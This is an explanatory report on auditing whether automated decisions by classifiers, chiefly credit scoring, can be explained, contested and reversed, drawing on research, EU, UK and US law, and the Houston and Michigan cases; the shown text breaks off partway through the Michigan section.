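# Can a deployed classifier be audited for whether its decisions can be challenged?

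## What explaining, contesting and verifying an automated decision mean

A classifier is a computer program that assigns cases to categories, such as "likely to repay" and "unlikely to repay". Most classifiers now in use are learned, which means an algorithm derives the rule from records of past cases instead of a person writing it. Banks, employers and public agencies use them to decide or help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. Laws and ethics codes often promise that people who are turned down will get an explanation and a chance to object. An audit, meaning a systematic check of a system against set criteria, can test whether an organisation keeps that promise, but the result depends on what was promised. A lender can explain a refusal without letting anyone object to it, and even a lender that hears every objection may never correct a mistake.

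In this report, the decision subject is the person the decision is about, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the classifier to make or support the decision.

### From a file to a decision

A classifier computes a score from features, which are recorded facts in a person's file, such as income, debts and years in a job. In lending, the score is often an estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay, and the lender gives loans to applicants who score above a threshold it chooses. Commercial scores can use other scales. For example, SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, combines twelve criteria from its stored records into a score between 100 and 999 points.

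Suppose a lender's model scores an applicant at 0.58, below the threshold of 0.60, so the lender refuses her. Her file wrongly gives her debt-to-income ratio (the share of her income that goes on debt payments) as 45 per cent instead of 38 per cent, perhaps because it still lists a car loan that she has paid off.

These figures are made up, but the feature is realistic. Lenders cited debt-to-income ratios in 42 per cent of US home-purchase denials in 2025, up from 35 per cent in 2021, according to NCRC (2026), an American association of community-lending groups. A ratio of 45 per cent would probably not get an American mortgage application denied by itself, since the St. Louis Fed's *What 30 Million Applications Reveal about Mortgage Denial Thresholds* finds that denial rates start to climb sharply only above 50 per cent. In the example, the ratio is one of several features, and it matters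 because the score is so close to the cutoff.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, provide a notation that shows where such a decision can go wrong. Let x be the applicant's true features and x̃ the features on file. Let p(x) be the real probability that someone with features x repays, p̂ the model's estimate of that probability, and τ the threshold. Ideally, the lender would approve exactly those applicants who will repay. It cannot know who they are, so it would settle for approving whenever p(x) > τ. In practice, it approves whenever p̂(x̃) > τ, using the features on file in place of the true features and the model's estimate in place of the real probability. Either substitution can change the decision.

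A correct probability can still lead to the wrong decision about an individual. Suppose that 59 of every 100 people with the applicant's true features repay. Refusing her then follows the lender's policy exactly, but it is a mistake if she is one of the 59. Nobody will find out, because she can't repay a loan she never gets. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision "epistemically correct" when it agrees with p(x) and the threshold, and "normatively correct" when it agrees with what the person would have done. An applicant can also object to the threshold, which is a choice about how many mistakes to tolerate, but she is then disputing the lender's policy rather than its facts.

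### Justification, recourse and contestability

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish three reasons people ask for explanations: justification, recourse and contestability.

Justification concerns whether the model as a whole predicts reliably, whether it treats groups fairly, and whether the deployer should be using it at all. The developer and the deployer bear the burden of proof, and experts produce the evidence, much of it from the model's record over many cases. The lender in the example may have done all of this well, but a model that is right about 95 applicants in 100 is still wrong about five. Its good record can't show whether a particular applicant is right when she says that she is one of the five.

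Recourse is the ability to get a better decision in future by changing one's own circumstances. It takes the past decision as correct. The lender might advise an applicant to bring her debt-to-income ratio down to 40 per cent and apply again. That is useful to someone at 45 per cent, but the applicant in the example is already at 38, so the lender is in effect telling her to pay off a debt she does not have.

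Contestability is the extent to which a decision subject can challenge a past decision as wrong and have it reviewed and, if wrong, reversed. Here, she wants the lender to correct the file and decide again. Huang and Grote point out that contestation, unlike recourse, puts the two sides at odds. A lender loses nothing by telling people how to become better borrowers, but exposing an error may damage trust in the lender or make it liable. Contestation also requires different information from recourse. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom an employer would have hired if he had had one more year of experience, and would also have hired if he had been white. Kenji can act on the fact about experience, while the fact about race is useless as advice but very useful in a complaint. A deployer that gives only the most "actionable" explanation will tend to leave out what a challenger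 needs.

Writers disagree about how broadly to define contestability. Huang and Grote limit it to information that a person can use as grounds to demand that the deployer revoke a decision. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), following the legal scholar Marco Almada, also includes channels of intervention. The broader definition suits an audit better because information does little for the applicant if nobody has to act on it.

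### What it takes to start a review, and to win one

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for an applicant's evidence. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a possibility of error serious enough that the deployer ought to review the decision. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision.

Loan statements that put the true ratio at 38 per cent meet the triggering standard. They do not yet meet the other standard, because the ratio is one feature among several and the corrected score might still be only 0.59. Somebody has to run the model again with the right figure. If the new score is above 0.60, the lender should approve the loan under its own rule. As Freiesleben and colleagues observe, a lender that still refused would be casting doubt on the model it relies on.

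The applicant can prove her ratio, but the lender holds the other half of the evidence she needs. To close this gap, Freiesleben and colleagues propose what-if access, which is the right of decision subjects to run the model on a limited number of inputs of their choice. They also name two other kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal. One is predictive multiplicity, where models that the data support equally well disagree about one person. The other is overruling evidence, which consists of facts the model didn't use that would reverse the decision if the lender took them into account, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.

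Huang and Grote judge explanations by the triggering standard, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify reversing a decision. A claim that an explanation "supports contestation" is hard to assess without knowing which standard it uses.

### Counterfactual explanations and LIME

*Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) notes that policy texts calling for explainability tend not to specify whether the explanation should cover the model in general or a single decision. Technical work on challenging decisions has mostly focused on local explanations. A local explanation is an account of why a model gave one particular output, usually produced by a separate method after the decision.

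A counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed these explanations for automated decisions. In its example, a bank turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells her that £45,000 would have been enough. An algorithm finds the explanation by searching for an altered input that flips the decision while staying as close as possible to the original, with every other variable held constant. Normally many altered inputs would flip the decision, and which one the algorithm finds depends on how it measures closeness. Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help people understand decisions, contest them and get better ones later. For example, an applicant who learns that she was turned down because of low income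 can reply that the bank has her income wrong.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME. To explain one prediction, LIME generates many variations on the person's file, gets the classifier's output for each, and fits a linear model with few features to the results, giving more weight to variations closer to the original. Formally, it picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where f is the classifier, πₓ is the weighting by closeness, L measures how badly g reproduces f's outputs in that neighbourhood, and Ω penalises complexity. The applicant would receive a short list showing that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her and her years in the job counted for her. Ribeiro and colleagues stress that the explanation is local, so a feature that matters near one person may hardly matter elsewhere.

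Both methods can work from the classifier's outputs alone. They describe how the model responds to the recorded features, but neither checks whether the record describes the person accurately, which matters a good deal in the loan example.

### The links in a challenge

An explanation is one step in the longer procedure of contesting a decision. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, assembled this procedure from 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. A person has to learn that a decision has been made and that she may contest it. She needs an explanation to judge whether a challenge is worthwhile. The remaining steps are a pathway to review, the review itself and a new decision. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, asks what would make people accept the authority of AI systems, and calls for a "credible second look"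 in which an impartial reviewer has access to what the case requires and remedies correct both the outcome and the rule behind it. Adding the decision subject's access to her own file gives a procedure with six parts, any of which can fail while the others work: notice, reasons, access to the record, a channel for review, a reviewer with power to reverse the decision, and a remedy.

If the applicant isn't notified of a decision, she may never learn there is anything to appeal. Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group, of American states that used algorithms without notifying people of decisions, or without adequately explaining the decisions or how to appeal them. If she is notified but given no reasons, she can appeal but has to guess what evidence to send, and may send payslips when the problem is her debts.

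Contesting a decision can also require access to the record, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the lender tells her, accurately, that her debt-to-income ratio was too high. She knows her ratio is 38 per cent, so she concludes that this lender wants a lower one and gives up. She would have realised something was wrong only if she had seen the figure the lender used, 45 per cent. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, in much the same position. A counterfactual explanation would expose the error if it named the ratio and a cut-off above her true figure, but many counterfactuals are available and nothing ensures that she receives that one. They think the lender would do better to show applicants the file and ask whether it is right, which they say guarantees that any error comes to light. That is a little strong, because people overlook mistakes in their own files, but it is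 hard to see what a counterfactual would add in a case like this.

Next she needs somewhere to send her evidence. Lyons and colleagues cite Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, which found that some platforms had no review process. Many of the 230 users who appealed ran into difficulties, such as getting no instructions or no reply.

The appeal may then reach an employee who opens the same file, sees 0.58 against 0.60 and confirms the refusal. Meaningful human review is reconsideration by someone with the authority, information and time to reverse the decision, and this employee may have none of these. Abiri warns of policies and review boards that organisations publicise but that change little in practice. Even a reviewer who finds the error may only correct the file and invite the applicant to reapply, by which time someone else may have bought the house. Many of the Australian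 submissions therefore asked for redress as well as review, including compensation and reversal of a decision's effects.

Some links can make up for others. An applicant who can read her whole file may spot the 45 per cent figure without any explanation from the lender. But if the reviewer cannot reverse the decision, nothing else in the lender's own procedure makes up for that.

### What an auditor can verify, and with what access

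An auditor might verify that a channel for challenges exists, that the reasons given match the model, or that well-founded challenges succeed. Passing one of these checks is little evidence of passing the others. Suppose the lender's website has an appeal form, and the refusal letter gives the debt-to-income ratio as the reason. When the auditor lowers that ratio alone, the score rises past 0.60, so the reason matches the model. The system passes the first two checks, but the applicant still has no loan. Comparing the explanation with the model could not have revealed that the 45 per cent figure was wrong, because the model did use that figure.

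An auditor will find it harder to establish whether well-founded challenges succeed, because this requires an independent way to tell which challenges are well founded. A lender that reverses three in ten of the refusals people challenge could be generous, or it could be rejecting half of the well-founded challenges.

How far an auditor gets with any of this depends on access.

| Access | What the auditor can do in the loan example | What stays out of sight |
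|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Read the lender's criteria, notices and appeal rules | Whether staff follow them |
| Past decisions | Compare files, scores and outcomes across many applicants | Whether the files are accurate; how the model would treat new cases |
| Query access: the model's outputs for given inputs, without its code, weights or training data | Enter 38 in place of 45 and read off the new score | Which of the two figures is true |
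| The model itself | Trace how the ratio enters the score | Which figure is true; what reviewers do |
| Appeal files | See what evidence people sent and what the reviewer did with it | Everyone who never appealed |

Researchers have argued mainly about access to the model. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, hold that auditors should have at least query access. The same training data and procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so only the finished model shows how the deployed system behaves. They compare query access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to also inspecting every part. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, want auditors to have access to the model's inner workings too, along with "outside-the-box" material such as documentation and the findings of internal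 evaluations. The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, since Cen and Alur also say that query access is often not enough because, for instance, it cannot reveal what the developers intended.

Audits that use data on past decisions also depend on what the deployer shares. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. The auditor's task, about as simple as an audit gets, was to estimate how much results differed between demographic groups. When the simulated deployer trimmed or anonymised individual records before sharing them, error rates could rise enough to make the assessments unreliable. An audit of contestability has to go beyond group averages and follow individual cases from the file through the score to the appeal, and anonymised records may make it impossible to check a file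 against the person it describes.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether deployers keep their promises. Legal texts set out what people may demand, and court cases and inquiries record what happened when they could not get it. Mathematical proofs show the limits of what an explanation or an outside check could establish, even in favourable conditions. Researchers use computer tests to look for refusals that a person could not reverse through any change open to them, and for refusals that an equally good model would have reversed. Cryptographic methods let a deployer prove that an explanation came from the model it had committed to using. Questionnaires and rating scales are used to score the available procedures, while experiments and interviews show what people think of them. Appeal statistics and published audits of systems in use come closest to showing how often people with a good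 case win.

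## What the law lets a person demand and challenge

The law sets standards for an audit of contestability that a deployer can't choose for itself. In the European Union, most of them come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22(2) permits such decisions where a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Article 22(3) requires a deployer that relies on contract or consent to offer at least human intervention and a chance for the person to express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

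The regulation doesn't explain what contesting a decision involves. It sets no standard of proof and no rule on when a deployer must reverse a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues quote the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban, who call the right to contest "barely articulated". Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer should have the authority and ability to change the decision, and should look at all the relevant data, including anything new that the person sends in. An auditor can check a lender's procedure against these guidelines, but they provide no test of whether the lender decided a particular challenge correctly.

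### When a score counts as a decision

Because Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, it seemed to leave out credit bureaus, which calculate scores but don't lend. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in a case about the credit bureau SCHUFA (CJEU, 2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the decisions.

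The court in Wiesbaden that heard her case saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not owe her an explanation of the score, and the lender could not give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court of Justice closed the gap by reading "decision" broadly. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The bureau then owes her the information and the safeguards. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. Whether another bureau's score meets the test therefore depends partly on the facts. An auditor with access to past decisions could help settle this by counting how often lenders approve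 people despite a low score.

The ruling also made the legal basis for SCHUFA's business less certain. Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, so a bureau whose scores count as decisions needs an exception. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the German statute on scoring provided one, and the Court of Justice left that question for the Wiesbaden court to decide.

### What the explanation has to contain

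The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the law by failing to give her either meaningful information about the logic involved or proper reasons for withholding it. The agency gave her nothing more, and the Vienna city authorities, who had to enforce the ruling, decided that it had already done enough. The information she did have, including a score, contradicted the assessment by showing that her credit was very good.

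She went back to court, and the court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check all this, the agency would also have to supply a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, which would have given her almost enough material to audit the agency herself.

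In February 2025 the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. A person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. A company can't satisfy this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The CJEU suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is in substance a counterfactual explanation.

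The court also interpreted the right in light of its main purpose, which is to let people express their view and contest the decision. An auditor therefore has grounds to object to an explanation that is accurate but does not help a person challenge the decision.

In the loan example, the lender might write that a debt-to-income ratio of 40 per cent would have been low enough. That letter could well satisfy Article 15(1)(h) without showing the applicant the 45 per cent on file. The Court of Justice instead based her right to see that figure on the opening words of Article 15(1), which entitle her to the data themselves so that she can check them. An auditor should therefore test both the explanation and the copy of the data, since a lender could do well on one and badly on the other.

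Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy excused it from saying more, and an Austrian statute generally denied people access to data when that would compromise a trade secret. The court ruled out such blanket exclusions. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

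The ruling gives a person less help in checking whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked whether a person must be able to verify what a company tells them, since otherwise any company could supply false information. The Court of Justice answered that the explanation must describe what the company actually did, and that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the favourable score and the actual assessment. It did not give the customer the expert's list or any other means of checking. She noticed a problem only because her good score contradicted the refusal, and she probably would not have noticed a false explanation that was consistent with it. Data protection authorities are better placed to check, because Article 58 lets them obtain from a company all the information they need to do their work.

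### Whether the GDPR already provides the evidence

In Freiesleben and colleagues' reading, European law arguably entitles people to much more than an explanation. They say people already have a right to the feature values that the deployer used. They interpret the right to express a point of view as letting people submit overruling evidence, and an "explanation" as anything that helps a person understand the decision, which could include what-if access and information about predictive multiplicity. They also rely on recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, which calls on deployers to use appropriate statistical procedures, correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. They argue that the right to contest is effectively meaningless without this evidence.

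The argument is strongest for the feature values, where it doesn't depend on the preamble. Article 15 gives people access to their data, and Article 16 lets them have errors corrected. Both rights apply even if a human made the decision. The Court of Justice has said repeatedly that one purpose of access is to check that the data are correct.

There is also good support for letting people submit new evidence. An applicant can give the lender a new job contract as part of her point of view, and under the 2018 guidelines, the reviewer should consider it. The lender decides how much weight to give it. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the two sides would often have to negotiate this, because a lender usually has no model that can account for the new fact.

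A right to what-if access is more doubtful. The court in the Austrian case came close to supporting one when it mentioned telling people how a variation in their data would have changed the result. On that basis, the applicant could reasonably ask what her score would have been at 38 per cent. But the court said only that a judge could find such an explanation sufficient, and it didn't say that people may choose the variations or query the model themselves. A national court might order such access where nothing else would allow an effective challenge, though a lender could reply that one well-chosen counterfactual is enough.

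A right to be told about predictive multiplicity has the least support in the text. Article 15(1)(h) concerns the procedure the deployer actually applied, and the deployer did not apply the rival models and may never have trained them. Recital 71 has some legal force, since the CJEU held in the SCHUFA case that a national law authorising automated decisions must include the measures the recital describes. But a duty to minimise errors is for a regulator to enforce, and it is far from a right to be told what other models would have predicted. The argument would be stronger if the lender had trained several equally good models, knew that they gave different results for the applicant, and did not disclose this.

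Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals would cost deployers money and might expose proprietary information. They reply that it is questionable whether a deployer that can't properly support a challenge should automate the decision. That may be right, but it is an argument about what deployers ought to do. An auditor who reported a lender for not offering what-if access would be enforcing a rule that no court has yet established.

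### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, contains another right to an explanation. Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer to explain the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision and the main elements of the decision. The right covers the kinds of system listed in Annex III, including those used for credit scoring, recruitment and assessing claims for public benefits. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

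Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It is therefore mainly useful when a human makes the decision with a system's help and Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR may not apply. It doesn't include a right to have the decision reconsidered.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that this is still the Act's general starting date, although the AI Omnibus postponed many of the Act's rules. This amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. It neither changes nor postpones Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

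Article 86 has very little to apply to in practice. Article 6, which makes a system in Annex III "high-risk", is in one of the postponed sections. Article 86 arguably doesn't depend on Article 6, because it refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. Even so, the amended Article 111(2) is a second obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before Chapter III applies, the Act binds its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on.

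Read literally, the exemption puts every private lender's current scoring system outside Article 86, even after December 2027, as long as the system's design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, because the recital that explains it is mostly about whether makers of AI systems need new certification. For now, an auditor who cited Article 86 against a lender would have a weak case.

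The delay also affects the information a deployer would need to explain a decision. Agent Liability EU's guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that deployers must base their explanations on the instructions that the system's provider supplies under Article 13. Article 13 is also in a postponed section, as are the duties to keep logs and to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them.

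### Proposals to loosen Article 22, and the British version

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025, in the same package as the AI Act amendments. Its draft rewrites the right not to be subject to automated decisions as a list of conditions under which deployers may make them. It also specifies that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The safeguards in Article 22(3) would stay. The regulation the EU adopted in July 2026 amends the AI Act but not the GDPR. The change to Article 22 depends on a separate bill, and until that passes an auditor has to use the existing wording.

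In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already loosened the rules on automated decisions by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Most automated decisions no longer need to fit one of Article 22's three exceptions, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Deployers must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", which makes it harder for deployers to avoid the rules by having an employee click "confirm".

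### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

American credit law applies equally to decisions made by people and machines. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

The reasons can still be very brief. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. The applicant in the example might receive a letter that cites "excessive obligations in relation to income", a phrase from the regulation's sample form, and does not mention the 45 per cent.

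If the paid-off car loan came from a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also lets her get a free copy of the report, find the error and dispute it with the credit bureau, which normally has 30 days to investigate. But neither law makes the lender reconsider her application once the bureau has corrected the report. She may have to apply again, with the same risk of losing the house in the meantime.

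One of the most useful parts of Regulation B for an auditor is its record-keeping rule. Lenders must keep a consumer's application, the information they used to evaluate it and the notice they sent for 25 months. With these records, an auditor can check whether the stated reasons fit the file. Applicants can also sue lenders who break the rules, so a court may see the records too.

### Colorado's right to human review

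Colorado has gone further than federal law by giving people a right to a review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed in May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 law that required deployers to manage risks and carry out impact assessments. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), businesses had criticised those requirements, and the new law moves towards disclosure and individual rights. The change removes a ready-made document, the impact assessment, that auditors could have examined.

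The law covers lending, employment, housing, insurance, education, health care and essential government services. It applies where an automated system "materially influences" a decision, meaning its output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it therefore covers decisions that a human makes with the help of a score.

Deployers must notify people that they use such a system, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, the deployer must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language and explain the person's rights. It must also explain how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. These requirements don't include giving the reasons for the decision. A lender could explain that a scoring model "played a significant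 part" and list "credit history" among the types of data without saying what counted against the applicant. Federal law partly fills this gap for credit decisions, and a lender can combine the federal notice with this one if the result meets both sets of requirements.

A person can then ask for instructions on how to see her data and correct errors in it, and for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The law defines the reviewer as someone with authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained, must consider the available relevant primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the system's intended use, its limitations, the categories of inputs and the principal factors behind the output.

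An auditor could turn most of this definition into a checklist, whereas the GDPR offers less to work with. The definition would exclude an employee who merely confirms the score. However, it doesn't mention time, and even a trained reviewer with full authority may not be able to review a case properly in four minutes. The law also, strangely, requires the reviewer to know the principal factors but gives the applicant no express right to know them.

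The biggest qualification is that deployers have to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a term that isn't in the law's list of definitions. A lender might argue that it can't afford to have trained staff reconsider thousands of small loans. The right to correction doesn't solve this problem, because it excludes predictions and scores. The applicant can have 45 changed to 38, but she can't demand that the lender correct the 0.58 that came from it. For that she needs a review, which the lender may be able to refuse.

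Deployers must keep records for at least three years after a decision, or longer if another law requires it. The records must be those reasonably necessary to show compliance, such as version identifiers, changelogs and documents about changes made to reduce risks. Version identifiers matter because an auditor who doesn't know which version scored an applicant can't reproduce her score. The law's examples don't include applicants' inputs, their scores or the outcomes of reviews. Without some of these, a deployer would have trouble proving that it conducted meaningful reviews, but the law leaves it room to decide what is necessary.

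Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that individuals can't sue under it and that it includes a procedure for deployers to fix violations. The attorney general has to adopt rules by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) scheduled a public hearing for 26 October on a draft. According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, the draft includes detailed standards for the notices and for meaningful human review. Auditors will need the final version, because the statute alone leaves much open to dispute.

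### California's choice between opting out and appealing

Regulations that California's privacy agency finalised in September 2025 require businesses to notify people before using an automated system to make a significant decision about them. Businesses must also let people opt out, with some exceptions, including one for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. If a person asks, the business must explain the logic of the system and how it used the output in their case. Businesses that already use these systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

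The regulations apply only to systems that replace or nearly replace human decision-making. They don't cover a business if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. An auditor could therefore read the same facts about a reviewer as evidence that the business has a good appeal process or that the regulations never required one. The auditor would have to find out what the reviewer actually does before knowing which rules to apply.

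Their reach in lending is also limited. California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws already cover, probably including most of the file in the loan example. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026), Colorado's rules will probably have a wider influence, partly because they apply to data that California exempts.

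### Who covers what, and who may check

None of these laws gives an independent auditor a right to examine a system without the deployer's consent. Checking is mostly up to regulators and courts. Under the amended AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents, but they must request them through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. A few other laws require some evidence to be made public, such as New York City's law on audits of hiring tools and the appeal rules in the EU's Digital Services Act.

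The table uses the six parts of a challenge from the loan example. "Reversal" in the remedy column means a duty to change a decision that turns out to be wrong. None of the laws explicitly imposes this duty.

| Law | Notice | Reasons | Access to the record | Channel for review | Reviewer with power to reverse | Remedy | Who may check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | Procedure and principles applied to the person's data | Yes | Yes, if solely automated | Expected by the 2018 guidelines | Corrected data, compensation; no stated duty of reversal | Data protection authorities, courts |
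| AI Act, Article 86 | Separate duty from December 2027 | System's role and main elements of the decision | No | No | No | None in the article | Market surveillance authorities |
| UK GDPR as amended in 2025 | Yes | Information about the decision and the logic involved | Yes | Yes, if no meaningful human involvement | Human intervention required | Corrected data, compensation; no stated duty of reversal | Information regulator, courts |
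| US federal credit law | Yes | Specific principal reasons | Credit report | Disputes with the credit bureau only | No | Corrected report, damages for violations; no stated duty of reversal | Federal regulators, courts in private lawsuits |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Yes | System's role, but not the factors | Yes | Where commercially reasonable | Yes | Corrected data, reconsideration; no stated duty of reversal | Attorney general |
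| California, by January 2027 | Before use | Logic and use of the output, on request | Yes, with large exemptions in finance | If the business offers appeals instead of an opt-out | Yes, if it offers appeals | Corrected data; no stated duty of reversal | Privacy agency, attorney general |

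## Court cases and inquiries into decisions that could not be challenged

Courts and official inquiries have examined several automated systems whose decisions people could not effectively challenge. A Houston school district used scores from a secret formula to decide which teachers to dismiss. Michigan's unemployment agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The Australian government claimed debts from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis.

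None of the three systems was a learned classifier like the lender's model in the loan example. Houston's, a statistical model that estimated each teacher's effect from test results, came closest. Michigan's software followed fixed rules, and the central step in Australia's was dividing a person's income by a number of fortnights. The cases are still relevant because a person needs notice, reasons, access to the record and an effective review whatever kind of program produced the decision.

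### Houston's teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston Independent School District rated its teachers partly with EVAAS, a model owned by the software company SAS. The model compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the statewide average for the same grade or course, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). Dividing the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, gave an index with five bands. A teacher at −2.01 was in the lowest band and one at −1.99 in the next, although the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between them.

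In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. It missed that goal by a wide margin, but between 20 and 25 per cent of those teachers left in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014.

A teacher facing dismissal had a right to a hearing, where she could have a representative, cross-examine witnesses and present her own evidence. But the district gave her only a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to her, not the data and code she would have needed to recalculate her score. SAS kept its code and equations secret from the district too. The district never checked the scores or hired anyone to check them, and the teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them even with far more access to the code than any teacher had.

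If someone had found a mistake, the district would not have corrected it promptly. It told teachers that changing one teacher's information would require paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. The court concluded from this that a teacher could verify her own score only with the data behind all the scores. What-if access would therefore have helped her less than the loan applicant, because her score also depended on the results of students she had never taught.

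The court relied on a 1982 ruling about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. An appeals court had held that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, required a chance to test the evidence independently, and that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute. The Houston court applied the same reasoning to the scores, but it didn't think SAS had to reveal its trade secrets. It said that if a public body can't use a secret algorithm and also respect due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy.

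The court only refused to throw out the teachers' due process claim before trial. It rejected their other claims, including one that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging teachers. The court replied that the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", as courts in similar cases had also held. The teachers could go to trial over whether the district had denied them a meaningful way to check the calculation of their scores, but not over whether the scores measured good teaching.

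The court also did not find that any particular teacher's score was wrong, which is unsurprising because nobody outside SAS could check the scores. The opinion mentions twelve union members whose permanent contracts the district moved to end over low scores. All twelve resigned, retired or took other posts without going through the formal proceedings, so they never used the hearing that had seemed a strong protection in the written rules.

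The two sides settled in October 2017. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that the district agreed to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 in legal fees. AFT, a national teachers' union, describes the agreement as a restriction on the use of such scores. The district had ended its contract with SAS before the settlement.

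### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using software called MiDAS in October 2013 to find and punish benefit fraud. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, federal judge Lawson (2020) describes how it worked. MiDAS compared benefit claims with the quarterly wages that employers reported. If an employer had not broken the wages down by week, MiDAS spread them equally over the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose a man earned $3,900 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost his job and then claimed benefits. MiDAS would record $300 in wages for every week, and he would seem to have been working while he claimed.

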